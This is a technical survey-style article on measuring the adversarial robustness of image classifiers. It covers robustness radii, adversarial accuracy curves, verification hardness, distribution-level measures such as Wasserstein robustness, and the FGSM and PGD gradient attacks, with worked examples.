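# Measuring the robustness of neural network classifiers: adversarial accuracy, robustness radii and distribution-level measures

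## Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the robustness radius

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is the degree to which the label stays correct when somebody alters the input slightly. Robustness became a separate research subject after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that alterations a person could hardly see would change the labels assigned by networks that recognised images well. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The usual test score does not reveal this weakness, because a network can classify nearly every unaltered image correctly and still misclassify nearly every altered one. Researchers have therefore defined other measures, of which the basic ones are the robustness radius of a single input and adversarial accuracy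 over a whole test set.

### Classifiers, test sets and clean accuracy

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, its brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The values usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully lit). The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label and predicts the label with the largest logit. Many networks then apply a function called softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, as probabilities do. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the prediction.

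Developers judge a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs that the network did not see in training. In theory, these are independent draws from a data distribution, the unknown probability distribution that produces inputs and their correct labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It estimates the chance of a correct label on a fresh draw. With 10,000 test images and a clean accuracy of 90%, the standard error of this estimate is only 0.3 percentage points. However, adversarial examples are found by deliberate search rather than drawn at random, so clean accuracy does not guarantee that the classifier will label them correctly.

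Most of the measurements in this field use four public image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey-scale, 28 by 28 pixels, ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size, 100 classes.
- ImageNet: much larger photographs, 1,000 classes in the version that classifiers usually face.

### Norms and budgets

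Whether an alteration counts as small depends on how one measures it. Write the alteration as a list of changes δ, one for each entry of the image. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single entry. Its ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 size is the number of entries that change at all. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it where it was.)

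These can disagree badly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Compare a faint shift of every entry by 8/255 with a single black pixel that turns white:

| Measure | Every entry shifts by 8/255 | One black pixel turns white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 3 |

The white dot and the faint shift are almost the same size in ℓ2. The dot has the largest possible size in ℓ∞, while the shift has the largest possible size in ℓ0. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count altered pixels instead of entries, which would give the dot a size of 1. They also caution that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. Robustness therefore has to be stated for a specific norm, and it can't be assumed for another norm without a separate test.

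The measurement also needs a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change it allows. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each entry move by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A stored value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 entries can change by this much at once, each in its own direction.

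*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, fixes the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR collections, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These budgets come from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted region. Without that condition, a changed prediction might be correct. Much smaller budgets can also cause errors. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which alters it by at most 1/255.

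The threat model consists of the norm, the budget and the attacker's assumed knowledge of the model. The *RobustBench* leaderboard uses the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network completely.

### The radius of an input and the accuracy of a model

Take an input x with correct label y. An adversarial example for x is an altered input x + δ, with δ inside the budget and every entry still between 0 and 1, to which the classifier gives some label other than y. The robustness radius of x is the size of the smallest alteration that makes the classifier wrong. With d entries in the input and logits f₁, f₂ and so on,

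r(x, y) = min { ‖δ‖ : x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ and fⱼ(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ) for some j ≠ y }.

Because the "≥" counts a tie for the largest logit as an error, a smallest harmful alteration exists whenever any harmful alteration does. If the classifier is already wrong on x, the radius is zero.

Adversarial accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs whose radius exceeds ε:

A(ε) = (number of test inputs with r(x, y) > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs).

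Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the same definition under the more common name of robust accuracy. The inequality is strict because an input with a radius of exactly 4/255 has an adversarial example of size 4/255, which a budget of 4/255 permits. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, and as ε increases, A(ε) can only stay level or fall.

A second convention defines the radius as the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not the original prediction is correct. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) use this convention in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call the distance the maximal safe radius in *When to Trust AI*. The two conventions agree on correctly classified inputs but differ on the rest. For example, a classifier that labels everything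 a cat never changes its prediction, so the second convention gives it an infinite radius on every input, including pictures of dogs. Wang and colleagues avoid rewarding such a classifier by counting only inputs that have a large enough radius and are classified correctly. They call this share astuteness. It is the same as adversarial accuracy, except that its definition uses "at least" where the formula above uses "more than".

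The first measurements showed how small radii can be in an accurate model. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, and searched for the smallest change to each training image that would cause a misclassification. Changes that averaged 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on those images to zero. Over the 784 pixels of a digit, these averages correspond to ℓ2 sizes of about 1.6 and 1.8, roughly the size of the change needed to turn three black pixels white. In the same experiments, random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

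The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training inputs to raise the network's error and the network learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a search for the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. A network given only ordinary training, with no such countermeasure, is called undefended.

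### Ten inputs, two models

Suppose models A and B see the same ten test inputs and each gets one wrong. Their radii, in units of 1/255, are as follows:

- Model A: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9
- Model B: 0, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7

Counting the radii above each budget gives the adversarial accuracies:

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
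| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models have a clean accuracy of 90%. At ε = 4, model B has an adversarial accuracy of 90% and model A has 40%. At ε = 8, model B drops to 0% while model A stays at 40%. Each row of the table gives a robustness curve, which is adversarial accuracy as a function of ε, and the two curves cross between ε = 5 and ε = 6. Model A has large robustness radii on four inputs and very small ones on five, whereas model B has moderate radii on nine. Which model is better depends on the alterations one expects, so ranking them by a single summary, such as the mean radius, involves an assumption about which alterations matter.

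The rankings of real models also change with ε. Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the budgets of the *RobustBench* leaderboard and found that nearly every defence changed rank. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten models shifted by at least two. Reporting the whole curve addresses this problem, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed. That paper plots the error rate, so its curves rise where the ones here fall. But *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) looked at 22 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

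### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

So far the radii were simply given. For a linear classifier with two classes they really are easy to obtain. If the sign of the score w·x + b decides the label, a correctly labelled input has an ℓ2 radius of |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. For ℓ∞ the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains. (Both formulas ignore the limits at 0 and 1.)

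Networks with hidden layers have no such formula. Most of them consist of ReLUs, units that either pass a positive value on unchanged (active) or replace a negative one with zero (inactive). Fixing the state of every unit makes the network linear, and finding the nearest error then becomes a standard optimisation problem. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which is small by modern standards but still allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

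A solver doesn't have to try every combination, and the one Katz and colleagues built could ignore many of the units in practice. But they also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true-or-false variables meets all m clauses, each of them a demand such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns any such puzzle into a small ReLU network with one input entry per variable. When every entry is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the output is the number of clauses that the assignment meets. Rounding an input to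 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so fractional entries bring no advantage. The output is 0 when every entry is ½.

This becomes a question about a radius if a classifier assigns the label "yes" when the output exceeds m − ½ and "no" otherwise. The starting point has every entry equal to ½, and its correct label is "no". Every assignment lies at an ℓ∞ distance of ½ from this point. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, the output reaches m there, so the radius is at most ½. If none does, the output never exceeds m − 1, so no perturbation of any size changes the label. Computing the radius therefore determines whether all the clauses can be satisfied.

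The problem remains hard under several simplifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a closely related problem, whether a network can reach a given set of outputs, stays NP-hard for networks of very restricted structure. Approximation is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest ℓ1 alteration, where n is the number of neurons. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved, under a standard assumption, that adding a little random noise to every weight, which would disrupt any precise alignment among them, still leaves no exact method that is fast on all networks.

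These theorems concern the worst case, and Soltanalian points out that he does not claim typical trained networks are hard. Image classifiers have still proved difficult in practice, and Croce and colleagues left exact methods out of their benchmark because those methods did not scale to large enough models.

### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers work with bounds on the robustness radius instead of its exact value. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound, however the attacker found it, because the radius can be no larger than the size of the alteration that produced it. A proof that every alteration up to a certain size leaves the label correct gives a lower bound, called the certified radius.

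If one of model B's inputs has a radius of 5/255, an attack might find an adversarial example at 7/255, and a proof might cover all alterations up to 3/255. These results would establish that the input survives a budget of 3/255 and fails at 7/255, but not what happens in between. In fact, it survives at 4/255 and fails at 5/255 and 6/255. A failed attack or proof attempt at these budgets wouldn't settle the question, because a better search might have found an adversarial example and a less crude proof method might have shown that the network is robust on that input.

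The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. The share of inputs that an attack fails to break is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, and the share that a proof covers, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats adversarial accuracy as an interval and aims to narrow it with better verification. Plotting accuracy against budget using the distances an attack found, instead of the true radii, gives a curve that lies on or above the true one at every budget.

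Both bounds can be loose. Croce and colleagues report that certified methods often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks trained without certification in mind, so their leaderboard uses only the upper bounds that come from attacks. But a high score under attack can result from a weak attack rather than a robust model. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

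## Measures that describe a whole data distribution

A robustness curve shows how the radii are spread over a test set, but researchers who compare dozens of models usually want one or two numbers for each. They can average the radii, count those below a threshold, or calculate how much damage an attacker could do with one budget shared among all the inputs. No choice is standard, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of "global" robustness. The measures it lists under that name include means, minimums and threshold counts of radii.

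### The mean radius and the area under the curve

The mean radius is the sum of the radii divided by the number of inputs, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. In the ten-input example, the radii in units of 1/255 were 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9 for model A and 0, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 for model B. The sums are 45 and 54, so the means are 4.5 and 5.4.

The robustness curve gives the same numbers. As ε rises from zero, an input with radius rᵢ counts as robust until ε reaches rᵢ, and not afterwards. Write 1[rᵢ > ε] for a function that equals 1 while the input is robust and 0 from then on. The area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width rᵢ:

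rᵢ = ∫₀^∞ 1[rᵢ > ε] dε.

Now average over all n inputs and swap the sum with the integral:

mean radius = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ 1[rᵢ > ε] dε = ∫₀^∞ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ > ε] dε = ∫₀^∞ A(ε) dε.

The inner average in the last step is the share of inputs whose radius exceeds ε, which is adversarial accuracy. The average and the integral can also be swapped for a whole distribution, because the function being integrated is never negative. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) uses this swap to turn an integral over perturbation sizes into an average margin. For model A, adversarial accuracy is 90%, 70% and 50% over one unit of ε each, then 40% over six units, so the integral is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 4.5.

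When two curves cross, the difference between the models' means is therefore the area by which one model leads minus the area by which the other leads. Model B leads by an area of 1.8 between ε = 1 and ε = 6, and model A leads by an area of 0.9 between ε = 6 and ε = 9, so B's mean is 0.9 higher.

This sum counts all budgets equally, including very large ones. If model A's four largest radii were 12 instead of 9, its mean would be 5.7 and it would overtake model B, even though its accuracy at every budget below 9 would be unchanged. A classifier that labels every image a cat is right on a tenth of a test set with ten equally common classes, and no alteration can make it wrong on those images, so its mean radius is infinite. Even with each radius capped at 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ change, its mean is 0.1, or 25.5/255, nearly five times model B's.

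A lower cap solves most of this problem. If the integral stops at a budget M, it equals the mean radius with every radius above M counted as M. With M = 8, the cat classifier gets 0.8, model A 4.1 and model B 5.4. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) stops the integral at the largest perturbation at which a classifier still counts as viable, and approximates the area with the trapezoid rule from accuracies at a few budgets. With accuracies only at budgets 0, 2, 4 and 8, the rule gives 3.9 for model A and 5.4 for model B, close to the exact areas.

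*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) first divides the curve by the accuracy at the start of the interval, so every model starts at 1. This helps when the models start from different accuracies, but it removes clean accuracy from the score. The cat classifier never loses accuracy, so it would get a perfect 1.

Comparing classifiers by a single area can obscure which one is more accurate at a particular attack budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* reports results for small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks. The adversarially trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 62% at a budget of 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. A network trained with a different robust loss had 57%, 43% and 27%. By the trapezoid rule, their average accuracies between 1/255 and 8/255 are about 32% and 41%, which do not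 show that the adversarially trained network was more accurate at 1/255. The paper also proves that testing a few more budgets does not always solve this problem. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has higher adversarial accuracy than the other at every budget in one set and lower adversarial accuracy at every budget in the other set.

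In certification, the corresponding mean is the average certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) also counts misclassified inputs as zero when computing it, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises the measure. GREAT Score estimates a similar mean without attacks, using images from a generative model.

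### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, ignored large radii altogether. In their view, once an input withstands every alteration up to a threshold ε, it does not matter how much further its radius extends. Write ρ(x) for the size of the smallest ℓ∞ alteration that changes the network's prediction on x. They proposed two statistics:

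- Adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = P[ρ(x) ≤ ε], the share of inputs that fail within the threshold.
- Adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε], the average radius of the inputs that fail.

A smaller severity figure is worse because it means smaller alterations are enough to change the classifier's prediction. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used a threshold of 20/255.

The figures below cover only the nine inputs that each model classifies correctly, because ρ is not given for the misclassified inputs, where it can be positive. At ε = 8, model A fails on five of the nine, with radii 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so its frequency is 5/9 and its severity is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. Model B fails on all nine, so its frequency is 9/9 and its severity is 54 ÷ 9 = 6. Model A fails less often, but much smaller alterations are enough to make it fail. At ε = 4, model A's figures are the same, while model B's frequency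 is zero and its severity is undefined because there are no failures to average.

When the frequency is computed only over correctly classified inputs, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − frequency). For model A at ε = 8, this is 90% × 4/9 = 40%.

Severity alone isn't enough to rank models. Suppose one of model A's radii shrank from 9 to 8. The model would be worse, and its frequency would rise to 6/9, but its severity would appear to improve from 1.8 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as the more important number and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

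Both statistics depend on radii that one can usually only estimate. Bastani and colleagues searched the region around each input where the network is linear, so that they could find the nearest change of label by solving a linear program, an easy optimisation problem. A closer adversarial example may exist outside that region, so their radii are upper bounds and their frequencies are, if anything, too low. Severity could be wrong in either direction. If model A's radius of 3 were overestimated as 10, that input would drop out of the average and the severity would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. An estimate of 5 would raise the severity to 2.2.

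They also showed that a network's measured robustness can depend on the search method. On MNIST, they fine-tuned a network on adversarial examples from the older search method of Szegedy and colleagues. The network then looked more robust when measured with the same method, but not with the linear program. Fine-tuning on examples from the linear program improved its measured robustness under both methods.

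### Astuteness

A frequency based on ρ takes no account of whether the original prediction was right, whereas the astuteness of Wang and colleagues does. They defined it over inputs drawn from the data, and not over all possible inputs, because any classifier that uses more than one label has inputs right next to its decision boundary:

astuteness at r = P[ρ(x) ≥ r and f(x) = y].

The "at least" matters only when some inputs have a radius of exactly r. Model B's astuteness at 5 is 90%, while its adversarial accuracy at 5 is 60%. Wang and colleagues point out that astuteness, unlike clean accuracy, can't be measured directly without a certified lower bound on each radius. In their experiments, they approximated it with attacks.

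| Measure | Model A | Model B | What it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 4.5 | 5.4 | Average alteration needed to cause an error |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 8 | 40% | 0% | Share of all inputs that withstand alterations up to 8 |
| Astuteness at r = 7 | 40% | 30% | Share of all inputs that are correct and withstand alterations smaller than 7 |
| Adversarial frequency at ε = 8 | 5/9 | 9/9 | Share of correctly classified inputs that fail within 8 |
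| Adversarial severity at ε = 8 | 1.8 | 6 | Average alteration needed on the inputs that fail |

### Three definitions of adversarial error

These measures do not all count the same events as errors. Let x′ be an altered version of x, and let c(x) and c(x′) be their correct labels. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction f(x′) with:

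- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The prediction differs from the correct label of the original input.
- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The prediction differs from what it was before.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The prediction is wrong for the altered input.

Adversarial accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, and Bastani and colleagues use the prediction-change definition. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the alteration doesn't change the correct label.

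Without those conditions they can all disagree. Imagine grey patches with a brightness between 0 and 1, where the correct label is "light" above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. One classifier switches labels at exactly 0.5 and is therefore perfect. Another switches at 0.6. The distance to the nearest error is then as follows:

| Classifier and input | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
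|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.5, brightness 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | infinite |
| Switches at 0.6, brightness 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Switches at 0.6, brightness 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer when the patch is brightened to 0.52. This counts as an error under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions because both are based on the assumption that such a small alteration can't change the correct label. The other classifier wrongly still answers "dark" at 0.52, but this counts as an error only under the error-region definition. At 0.55 the same classifier is wrong on the unaltered input, so its radius is zero except under prediction change.

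Diochnos and colleagues found much larger disagreements in a standard learning problem. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct label is "true" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose that five bits matter, but the classifier has learned to require those five and 95 others. A typical string has about 50 zeros among these 100 bits, so changing the prediction takes about 50 flips, and the classifier is very robust by the prediction-change definition. It is fragile by the error-region definition, because an attacker can cause a wrong answer by flipping just the zeros among the five relevant bits, about 2.5 on average. The correct label is then "true", but the classifier still predicts "false".

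They recommend the error-region definition for this reason. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this definition is hard to apply in practice because altered inputs usually have no labels of their own, and it uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. The choice makes little difference for accurate image classifiers and small budgets, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in that setting. The choice makes a large difference in theory, because a perfect classifier has no errors under the error-region definition but can have a small radius under the other two. A theorem about a trade-off between accuracy and robustness may therefore hold for one definition and fail for another. Liu (2026),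 in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, argues that mixing up the definitions has produced claims that only seem to contradict each other.

### An attacker with an average budget

Adversarial accuracy is ordinarily measured with the same limit on how much an attacker can alter each input. If the inputs shared one overall limit instead, the attacker could alter easy inputs less and hard ones more. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built attacks that use a shared limit and measured how far accuracy falls.

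Their definition uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. In the version with exponent p, moving an image by a distance d costs dᵖ, and the distance between the distributions is the p-th root of the average cost. Changing an image's label has infinite cost, so the attacker can only alter the images. Wasserstein adversarial accuracy at budget δ is the lowest accuracy that the classifier has on any distribution within distance δ of the original one. If the attacker moves the n test images by d₁, …, dₙ, the constraint is

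((d₁ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) ≤ δ.

As p grows, the largest move increasingly dominates the left-hand side. At p = ∞, no image may move by more than δ, so the attacker can't transfer any budget between images. Images with a radius of at most δ are misclassified and the rest are not, so the measure is the same as ordinary adversarial accuracy.

For finite p, the attacker may still move every image by up to δ, because the average can't exceed δ if no single move does. The Wasserstein accuracy is therefore never higher than the ordinary adversarial accuracy. It is usually lower, because an image with a radius of 1 needs a move smaller than δ, which lets the attacker move other images by more than δ.

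Take p = 1 and an average budget of 1/255, which gives the attacker 10 units for ten inputs. Against model A, the misclassified input needs no change, and the next five need 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 units. The last unit is enough to change an input with a radius of 9 one time in nine, which is allowed because the attacker chooses a distribution. In total 6.11 of the ten inputs fail, so accuracy is 38.9%. Against model B, the 10 units are enough for two inputs with a radius of 5, and accuracy is 70%. When each input may move by at most 1 unit, accuracy is 70% for A and 90% for B. With p = 2 the distances are squared, so large moves use more of the budget, and the accuracies lie in between, at 50% for A and 86% for B.

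An attack with a given average budget breaks the most inputs by taking them in order of increasing radius, until the budget runs out at some radius t. Apart from the fraction broken at the end, the result is the ordinary adversarial accuracy at the larger budget t. For p = 1, the average budget needed to break every input with a radius of up to t is the share of such inputs times their average radius, which is adversarial frequency times severity (computed here over all inputs, with a radius of zero for misclassified ones). Breaking every input takes an average budget equal to the mean radius, so models A and B would fall to zero accuracy at average budgets of 4.5/255 and 5.4/255.

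An average budget can allow changes large enough to alter an image's correct label. Researchers choose ordinary budgets, which limit the change to each image, to prevent this. In the example, the attacker moved one of model A's inputs by 9/255 under an average budget of 1/255. The attacker also needs to know the whole data set to decide how much to change each image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) accordingly treats the threat as a shift of the test distribution, which the adversary chooses after seeing the model and the training distribution.

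### Results on CIFAR-10

Bai and colleagues tested networks from the *RobustBench* leaderboard with p = 2. Their attack repeatedly moves each image in the direction that raises a loss, takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, and scales all the alterations back when they exceed the shared budget. They tried three losses. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. DLR (difference of logits ratio) measures the gap between the correct logit and its strongest rival, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. ReDLR is the same, except that it is zero for images that are already misclassified, so that the attacker doesn't waste budget on them. For comparison, they used the leaderboard's results under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with a fixed budget per image. The average accuracies were:

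| Attack | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget per image, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Average budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Average budget, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Average budget, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In theory, an attacker with an average budget can do at least as much damage as one with a fixed budget per image. Yet three of the six accuracies measured with an average budget are higher than the AutoAttack figures, so the attacks that produced them must have been poor. ReDLR produced the expected drop, of 12 points in ℓ∞ and 14 in ℓ2.

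The drop varied a lot between networks. Two large networks of the same architecture, listed as Gowal2021Improving and Rebuffi2021Fixing, had almost the same ordinary adversarial accuracy at 8/255 (66.11% and 66.58%). With an average budget, their accuracy fell to 59.34% and 47.97%.

However, a rough calculation shows that the true values are probably much lower. In units of 1/255, the budget allows a mean squared alteration of 64. The Gowal network classified 88.74% of the unaltered images correctly, so 22.63% of the images fail under alterations of at most 8, and breaking them uses at most 0.2263 × 64 ≈ 14.5 of the budget. This leaves at least 49.5 for images with larger radii, but the attack broke only another 6.77% of the images. If no attack could do better, those images would need alterations of about 27/255 (root mean square), and the network's ordinary adversarial accuracy would still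 have to be about 59% at 27/255. That is hard to believe, because its accuracy drops from 80% to 66% between 4/255 and 8/255. The difference between the two networks may therefore come partly from the attack working better on one of them.

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the weak results by training five robust networks for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples with an average budget. Accuracy under the p = 2 attack rose in all five, by 1.2 to 9.7 points. Ordinary adversarial accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in the two networks previously trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points in the three previously trained on additional or synthetic images. Clean accuracy fell in all five, by 1 to 3.6 points. The test attack was nearly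 the same as the one used in training, so some of the gain may be the kind of overfitting that Bastani and colleagues found on MNIST.

### A fast estimate from gradients

The 2023 paper also contains an estimate of adversarial accuracy that requires no lengthy attack. Let V(δ) be the highest average loss that an attacker can cause with budget δ. For small δ it grows in a straight line:

V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δΥ, with Υ = (E‖∇J‖^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

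Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For ℓ∞ changes, its size ‖∇J‖ is the sum of the absolute derivatives, because moving every entry by δ in the direction that raises the loss increases it by about δ times that sum. With a fixed budget per image (p = ∞, q = 1), Υ is the average of these sizes. With p = 2, Υ is their root mean square, which gives more weight to images with large gradients.

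The next step turns loss into accuracy. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. If turning a correct image into a misclassified one raises its loss by W − C on average, then a total increase of δΥ can convert at most a share δΥ/(W − C) of the images:

A(δ) ≥ A(0) − δΥ/(W − C), approximately, for small δ.

For example, with a clean accuracy of 90%, C = 0.4, W = 2.4, Υ = 10 and δ = 2/255, the loss increases by 0.078 and accuracy falls by at most 3.9 percentage points, to no lower than about 86%.

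Computing this lower bound and a matching upper bound from a single attack step took less than 1.5 seconds in total for 100 images, while AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds depending on the architecture. On the leaderboard's networks, Bai and colleagues found the lower bound reliable at small budgets, but under the average-budget threat the gap between the bounds varied widely between networks.

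The paper calls the bounds certified, but the lower bound is proven only in the limit as δ goes to zero, not for any particular budget. The proof also assumes that an attack leaves the distribution of correctly classified images, and that of misclassified ones, almost unchanged. Real adversarial examples fit this assumption poorly, because an efficient attacker pushes images only just across the decision boundary, where the loss is lower than on a typical misclassified image. Each newly misclassified image may therefore raise the loss by less than W − C.

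At 8/255 the bound failed for some networks, because it was higher than their measured accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line approximation, which underestimates the loss at that distance. Estimating V(δ) with a multi-step attack makes the bound more accurate, but a 5-step version takes about five times as long and a 50-step version about fifty times.

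## Attacks at a fixed budget

Most published figures for adversarial accuracy come from attacks. The tester chooses a norm and a budget ε, runs an attack on every test image that the network classifies correctly, and counts the images for which the attack finds no adversarial example. The reported adversarial accuracy is their share of the whole test set. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes the reported figure too high, and many published figures have been far too high for this reason.

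### One gradient step

An attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the image. For each entry, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises when that entry increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses this gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker then moves any entry that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit. For example, if the gradient for three entries is 0.5, −2 and 0.01, and ε is 8/255, FGSM raises the first and third entries by 8/255 and lowers the second by 8/255. The third entry moves as far as the others, although it has little effect on the loss, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each entry separately and moving one does not reduce how far the others can move. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no ℓ∞ attack with the same ε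 could raise it further.

Real losses are curved, so FGSM can miss adversarial examples. For example, a network might misclassify an image when one particular entry rises by between 3/255 and 5/255, but classify it correctly beyond that. FGSM tries only the full step of 8/255, so it misses these errors.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

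x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))).

Here η is the step size and P is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region if a step leaves it. In the example above, an attack with steps of 2/255 reaches an adversarial example at 4/255 on its second step. Under ℓ∞ the projection treats each entry separately. If a pixel may range from 112 to 128 and a step takes it from 127 to 129, the projection sets it to 128. Under ℓ2 the attack steps along the gradient itself rather than its signs, and if the alteration is longer than ε, the projection scales the whole alteration down to length ε.

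PGD can start from the original image or from a random point in the permitted region. It only climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be high enough to change the label, so testers often run it from several random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run had an independent 20% chance of breaking an image, ten runs would have about an 89% chance of breaking it.

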